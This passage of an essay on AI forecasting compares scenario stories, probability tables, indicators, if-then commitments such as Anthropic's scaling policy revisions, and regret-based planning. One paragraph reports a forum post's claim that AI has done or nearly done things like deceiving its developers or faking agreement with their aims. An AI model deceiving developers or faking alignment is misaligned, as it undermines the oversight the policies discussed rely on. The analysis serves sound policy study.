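Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. He got many things wrong, but he anticipated training runs costing $100 million, American controls on chip exports, and AI systems that reason step by step before they answer. That is an impressive record for one forecaster, but it is weaker evidence for the method, because people remember the few old scenarios that turned out well and forget the rest.

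Considering only one scenario may do the most harm by skewing people's choice of policy. In the transport workshops, experts' support for a project rose if it was useful in the scenario they had been given and fell if it wasn't. Someone immersed in *AI 2027* would probably come to favour policies that help in a race between an American company and a Chinese one. Phadnis and colleagues found that the experts preferred more flexible investments after seeing several scenarios. That shift could matter more to a planner than a change in confidence.

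### What a story can expose

The best defence of detailed stories is that they can test plans, even if the stories never come true. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommended that anyone proposing a policy try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interests. It argues that many proposals would fail this test. For example, governments have responded to earlier automation by retraining workers. Someone writing a story in which this works for human-level AI has to name the new jobs and explain why AI won't soon do those too.

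The authors' best example is a mistake in a draft of their next scenario, in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before AI could outperform the best human programmers. While working out the details, they realised that neither country would have a reliable way to check that the other was keeping its word, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it, and they also changed their real policy priorities.

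A table of cases could have ruled out a robust agreement without verification only if somebody had already made verification one of its dimensions, and nobody had thought to ask about verification until the story required an answer. This is a strong argument, because tables are weakest on assumptions that nobody has questioned. Tversky and Kahneman also accept this use of scenarios. They think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, and they object only to relying on scenarios to judge its probability.

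The finished scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is explicitly a recommendation. In it, American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its detail gave readers specific claims to criticise. One objected that it assumes American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility of the government taking over the AI companies. Another found a footnote in which the world economy grows by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s, presumably a mistake for 200 times, which is about 70 per cent a year. Readers who think that rate absurd can dispute it, which they couldn't have done if the scenario had described only "rapid growth".

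The takeover objection also shows a limit of the method. Working through a story step by step tests the path its writers chose, but they can still miss points where events could go differently. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and several other drawbacks. A story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of. Writing one can make them more confident while they remain confused about the parts they skipped, and anchoring on a single story is "perhaps the biggest risk". The group recommends policies that would also work in other plausible worlds, and says that this is partly why it writes many different scenarios.

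### Which form of the practice to use

Stories alone have the weakest support as a way to judge probabilities. They make their own endings seem more likely. Considering more stories sometimes widens people's ranges and sometimes makes them more confident, and it can push the total of their probabilities above 100 per cent. The case for using stories to find mistakes in a plan is much stronger, but it rests on examples and argument because nobody has compared plans tested this way with plans that were not.

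There is more evidence for requiring forecasters' probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. The rule corrects the error that Tetlock found, it was part of a training programme that worked, and spreading probability over every outcome gives better ranges. Hu and Simmons's result is a reason not to expect too much from the rule, since people can follow it and still give their favourite case far too high a probability.

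None of these experiments tested using a separate model for each case, so the method has no direct experimental support. The argument for it is that calculating growth from stated equations gives the same answer however vividly the forecaster has imagined the result, and whether or not they have just looked at a neighbouring case. These influences can still affect the probabilities of the cases, which people still choose by judgement, and the inputs to the models.

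A trial would not be hard to run. Organisers could ask several hundred forecasters the same questions about AI, all of which would be settled within a year or two. They could randomly assign each forecaster to work unaided, with stories, with a list of cases whose probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, or with the same list and a model for each case. They could then count how often each group's 90 per cent ranges contained the answer.

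Until somebody does this, the experiments on imagination suggest writing down the probability of each case before exploring any of them in detail. Forecasters can then use stories to look for missing assumptions, and change a probability only when they can name the fact or argument behind the change.

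## How can one tell which case is coming true, and what can be done before then?

A fact helps a forecaster tell which case is coming true only if it is more likely in one case than in another. For two cases $A$ and $B$ and a piece of evidence $E$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Suppose the two cases start out equally likely. Evidence three times as likely in $A$ as in $B$ makes the odds 3 to 1, so the probability of $A$ rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A second, unrelated piece of evidence of the same strength raises the odds to 9 to 1 and the probability to 90 per cent. But evidence with a 95 per cent chance in both cases does not change the odds, however impressive it is. A common example is a new AI system that beats the old records, which is likely under both steady progress and takeoff.

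Sarma and colleagues match indicators to the questions that divide forecasters. For example, they match adoption beyond pilot projects to the question of diffusion, and the share of AI research done by AI to the question of takeoff. However, they warn that companies may need to automate more research just to keep up the present pace, for example if ideas keep getting harder to find. In that case, the share would probably rise with or without a takeoff.

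### The evidence of 2026

Several results from 2026 count against the case in which AI progress stalls. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Anthropic reported that one of its internal systems had found the core algorithm with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. The same month, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from the previous record of 169. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, and the new score was above that trend.

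All this would have been very unlikely if progress had already stalled, but it is much weaker evidence against a later stall. Suppose a forecaster gives a stall a 30 per cent chance, and thinks it equally likely to begin in any of the ten years from 2026 to 2035. Ruling out 2026 lowers the chance of a stall only to 28 per cent (27 out of the remaining 97). If the stall could begin only in 2026 or 2027, ruling out 2026 would lower it to 18 per cent. A case therefore needs dates before anyone can test it. In GO-Science's Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, so a record score in 2026 fits it.

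These results also don't help much in telling steady progress from takeoff. In all five of GO-Science's narratives, AI outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the work, such as mathematical proof. The index doesn't show why scores rose, and it can miss differences in practical ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index, but averaged 17 points lower when Epoch AI graded both systems on tasks from its own work.

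The most familiar indicator of diffusion is unemployment, which HRD America put at 4.0 per cent in the United States in November 2026. That figure is good evidence that AI had not yet put a large part of the workforce out of a job, but poor evidence about how fast firms are adopting it. In Augmented Growth, firms adopt AI widely and unemployment stays stable. The three settings that Korinek and colleagues use all start from an economy in which people use AI for about 1.4 per cent of work, so unemployment near 4 per cent was likely under each of them. Building AI also creates jobs. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, but estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

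Demirer, Musolff and Yang came closer to measuring diffusion. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. Other work, such as testing and deciding what to build, is probably holding releases back, as Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model would predict.

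The two percentages can't show how long this will last. In the growth models' constant-elasticity formula, they fit an elasticity of 0.5 if coding is 36 per cent of the work, and then even unlimited coding could never raise releases by more than 56 per cent. But if coding is 25 per cent of the work, they fit an elasticity of 1, which sets no limit on releases. The gap could also be a delay while firms reorganise, in which case a repeat of the study in a year or two should find a smaller gap.

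A better indicator of diffusion is one on which the cases disagree. GO-Science supplies one in its economic assumptions for 2030:

| Narrative | Firms that have adopted AI by 2030 | Pace of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | A small proportion | Electricity in the early 20th century |
| Open Frontier | A sizeable minority | The internet in the early 21st century |
| Augmented Growth | About half | Smartphones in the 2010s |
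| Transformation Economy | The majority | Unprecedented |
| Take-Off | Most | Unprecedented |

A 2028 survey could help distinguish Slow Burn from Augmented Growth if it counted firms that had built AI into their work, not just firms where someone had tried it. It could not distinguish Transformation Economy from Take-Off, because that would require evidence about AI's effect on AI research.

### Triggers for thinking again

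Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider their assumptions. For anyone who assumes AGI is far off, they give two examples of such observations, which are AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

AI may already have reached the first trigger. GO-Science cites METR's estimates that the length of software tasks AI could complete with about a 50% success rate grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. At that pace, it would have reached two working weeks, or 80 hours, in about October 2026. If the length doubled only every seven months, it would reach 80 hours in September 2027. But a planner might reasonably require a 90% success rate before counting the trigger as reached, and that would take longer.

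On the second trigger, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures to help the public follow progress inside AI companies: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's own result for the first, 26 per cent. That result can't be compared directly with the trigger's threshold, which is about twice as high, because the trigger counts the research that AI substantially automates. AI can do most of the work on a project that a person leads, so that share could be well above 26 per cent.

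Sarma and colleagues don't want triggers to set off a response automatically. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests their designers expected to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any of these. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their importance once AI reaches them.

They would instead match each policy to the evidence that matters for it. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in a laboratory, before anyone can buy it. Help for displaced workers can wait for visible job losses, but only if the programmes and the money are ready by then, and setting those up takes years.

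### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is stricter than a trigger for reassessment because it also specifies the response in advance. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if an AI system has a certain capability, and to delay release or further development until they are. The main example is AI that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to ensure that determined users could not get such help and that terrorists were highly unlikely to be able to steal the system. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six capabilities that might deserve this kind of preparation. Companies can adopt the commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

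People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Suppose a developer promises to adopt safeguards costing $10 million if the capability appears. Someone who thinks it 80 per cent likely to appear within five years expects the promise to cost $8 million over that period, while someone who thinks it 5 per cent likely expects a cost of $0.5 million. The sceptic can accept the promise even if paying $10 million today would seem absurd. In practice the saving is smaller, because the developer has to design the safeguards before it needs them, and tests have to give warning while the capability is still some way off.

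Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and kept the first demanding commitment that came due. In May 2025, as a precaution, it switched on a set of safeguards called ASL-3, mainly against theft of its systems and their use in making weapons. Anthropic (2026) explained that its systems passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful systems had appeared by the time such studies ended.

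Anthropic changed the higher thresholds before it reached them. The third version of its policy, published in February 2026, no longer implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also made protection against theft by hostile states a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the next threshold for AI research had been a system able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, at which point Anthropic would have had to set out how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy drops both the threshold and that duty. Its only threshold for automated research is AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

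Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. The old policy had a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones, so the promise was always weaker than many people believed. A threshold that leads to an expensive pause also gives a company a reason not to admit reaching it. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the requirements changed somewhat when they became inconvenient and that the company has basically given up on hard commitments.

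The record supports Mowshowitz's view that the commitments were not binding. A promise does little to bind a company that can rewrite it shortly before it falls due. Anthropic kept the commitment it could keep even if its rivals made no similar one, and withdrew those that would have put it behind them. A government should probably expect companies to treat other voluntary commitments the same way unless their competitors face the same rule.

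Anthropic declared in November that it had met the new threshold, which had been in place for less than nine months. At that point, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company's planned measures include recording all critical AI development and having AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour. The more demanding measures are recommendations that the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had already finished one planned improvement in October, ahead of a January 2027 target. This was an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic therefore met a goal that nobody could enforce, though it had chosen that goal itself.

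Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold in July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it.

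Anthropic has also told investors that it failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner thinks this is a good reason to base such a declaration on expected progress, because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. But outsiders can't check those expectations, because forecasts for future systems are among the evidence that Anthropic kept METR from publishing.

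A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, proposes that companies honour the commitments they would have made a few years ago. In 2020, for example, people might have called for a pause if AI ever appeared to deceive its developers or to fake agreement with their aims. According to the post, AI has now done or nearly done everything on its list of such thresholds, so companies should pause. But anyone who writes a 2020 threshold today already knows which ones AI has passed, so thresholds that people actually wrote down in 2020 would be much better evidence.

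### Choosing a plan that suits several cases

Planners have to act before the indicators show which case is coming true. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for this situation. Analysts use a computer model to test several plans under a very large number of assumptions, look for the conditions in which each plan fails, and try to fix those weaknesses. They want a plan that does reasonably well across many futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

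One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much more a plan loses in a given case than the best plan for that case. In this invented example, a government can introduce a full set of AI safeguards now, wait, or follow a staged plan in which it trains staff and passes the necessary laws now and does the rest when an indicator shows it is needed. Each cell gives the loss, with the regret in brackets.

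| Plan | Slow progress | Steady progress | Takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 4 (4) | 2 (1) | 2 (0) | 4 |
| Wait | 0 (0) | 3 (2) | 10 (8) | 8 |
| Staged plan | 1 (1) | 1 (0) | 4 (2) | 2 |

The staged plan wins because its largest regret is only 2, although it is the best plan in just one of the three cases. The government didn't need to give the cases probabilities to compare the plans this way. For someone who does, the staged plan also has the lowest expected loss if they think slow progress is less than two thirds likely and takeoff is less than one third likely.

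The result depends on which cases the government lists. If it leaves out slow progress, the largest regret from acting early falls to 1, and acting early becomes the preferred choice. The Department of Health and Social Care made a similar omission when it tested its plans only against the three GO-Science narratives with advanced AI. That exercise would make any plan look better than it should if the plan's main drawback is wasted effort when AI disappoints.

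Adding a case can also change which plan comes out best. Suppose takeoff might come without a usable warning, so that the government never reaches the second stage. If the losses in that case are 3 for acting early, 12 for waiting and 11 for the staged plan, the staged plan's largest regret rises to 8 and acting early comes out best again. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards, which suggests that this case belongs in the table. But regret counts a case with a one in a thousand chance as heavily as a likely one, so anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a bad enough future.

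Lempert's method reduces this problem by testing plans against thousands of computed futures instead of three. It can't remove the problem, because the computer only varies the assumptions people put into the model. A government can at least check which case would change its decision if added or left out, and ask for a rough probability for that case alone.

Some measures belong in the first stage under almost any list. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050, and even if it came from an entirely new approach. They also make the second stage possible, since a government that can't test AI has to rely on companies to tell it when to act.

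### When the table goes out of date

The 2026 edition of GO-Science's scenarios includes the office's own account of what it revised.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 narrative | Main changes in score, out of 5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption from 2 to 1 | It now shows the lowest adoption plausible by 2030 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 | It now represents a slowdown instead of continued progress |
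| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 | Job losses on that scale need many firms to adopt AI |
| AI on a Knife Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, global cooperation from 2 to 1 | The two stories overlapped, and the race matters more |
| None | Augmented Growth | New | The set needed a better balance of risks and opportunities |

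Only some of these revisions reflect new developments. The clearest example is Open Frontier. Its capability score fell because AI had improved, so a story that once meant continued progress would now mean a slowdown. Because the scores are relative, a 3 in the first edition and a 3 in the second represent different abilities. A department that reused its old scores without rereading the narratives would therefore plan for the wrong future.

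Other revisions correct the reasoning. Mass unemployment needed widespread adoption in 2023 just as it does now. After reviewers' comments, the office also made worker displacement a separate uncertainty, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. It could have made both changes without any new information about AI. Publishing a table early is useful because outsiders can find such mistakes before anyone relies on it.

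The second edition is already partly out of date. In June 2026, the lowest capability that GO-Science considered plausible for 2030 was AI that supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs on its own. Four months later, an AI system found, without human help, the central step in refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. At least in theoretical computer science, AI had exceeded the minimum for 2030 more than three years early. The narratives about jobs and adoption may still be useful, but anyone who uses Slow Burn as the cautious case should now assume more capable AI than GO-Science did. Forecasters could make such failures easier to spot by stating, for each case, what observation would make them withdraw it, and by what date.

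### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the future it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It became a target for the semiconductor industry because companies knew they would fall behind if they missed it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI may have a similar effect by attracting money and talent to AI companies.

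Suppose that a published forecast of $f$ per cent for AGI by some date attracts enough investment to make the true chance

$$g(f)=10+0.8f.$$

A forecaster who publishes 20 per cent makes the true chance 26. Publishing 26 then makes it about 31. The forecasts settle at 50 per cent, the only forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. The rise from 20 to 50 would look like a response to mounting evidence, although nobody had learnt anything about how hard AGI is to build.

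Warnings can have the opposite effect. If publishing a risk of catastrophe of $f$ per cent leads to precautions that reduce the true risk to $40-f/2$ per cent, a forecast of 40 per cent halves the danger to 20 per cent. When no catastrophe happens, critics may conclude that the forecaster was wrong, and the forecast would count as a failure in a table of past predictions. A forecast of about 27 per cent would match the risk that remains after people respond to it, but few forecasters can predict the response well enough to calculate that figure.

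Conditional forecasts avoid some of this difficulty. A forecaster can publish two figures, such as a 40 per cent risk if governments do nothing and 10 per cent if they adopt a particular set of safeguards. Governments may well act because of the first figure, but that would not make it wrong. However, the figures would have to describe the effect of the safeguards themselves, which an ordinary conditional forecast does not measure.

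Indicators can change behaviour too. A company that reports rapid automation of its research may attract investors, who pay for chips that speed up the research further. If the same report would force the company to pause, the company has a reason to define automation narrowly. Outside evaluators with access to internal data reduce both problems, and Anthropic says it plans to embed several such teams. They will be most useful if the company can't redact the figures that show whether it has crossed a threshold.
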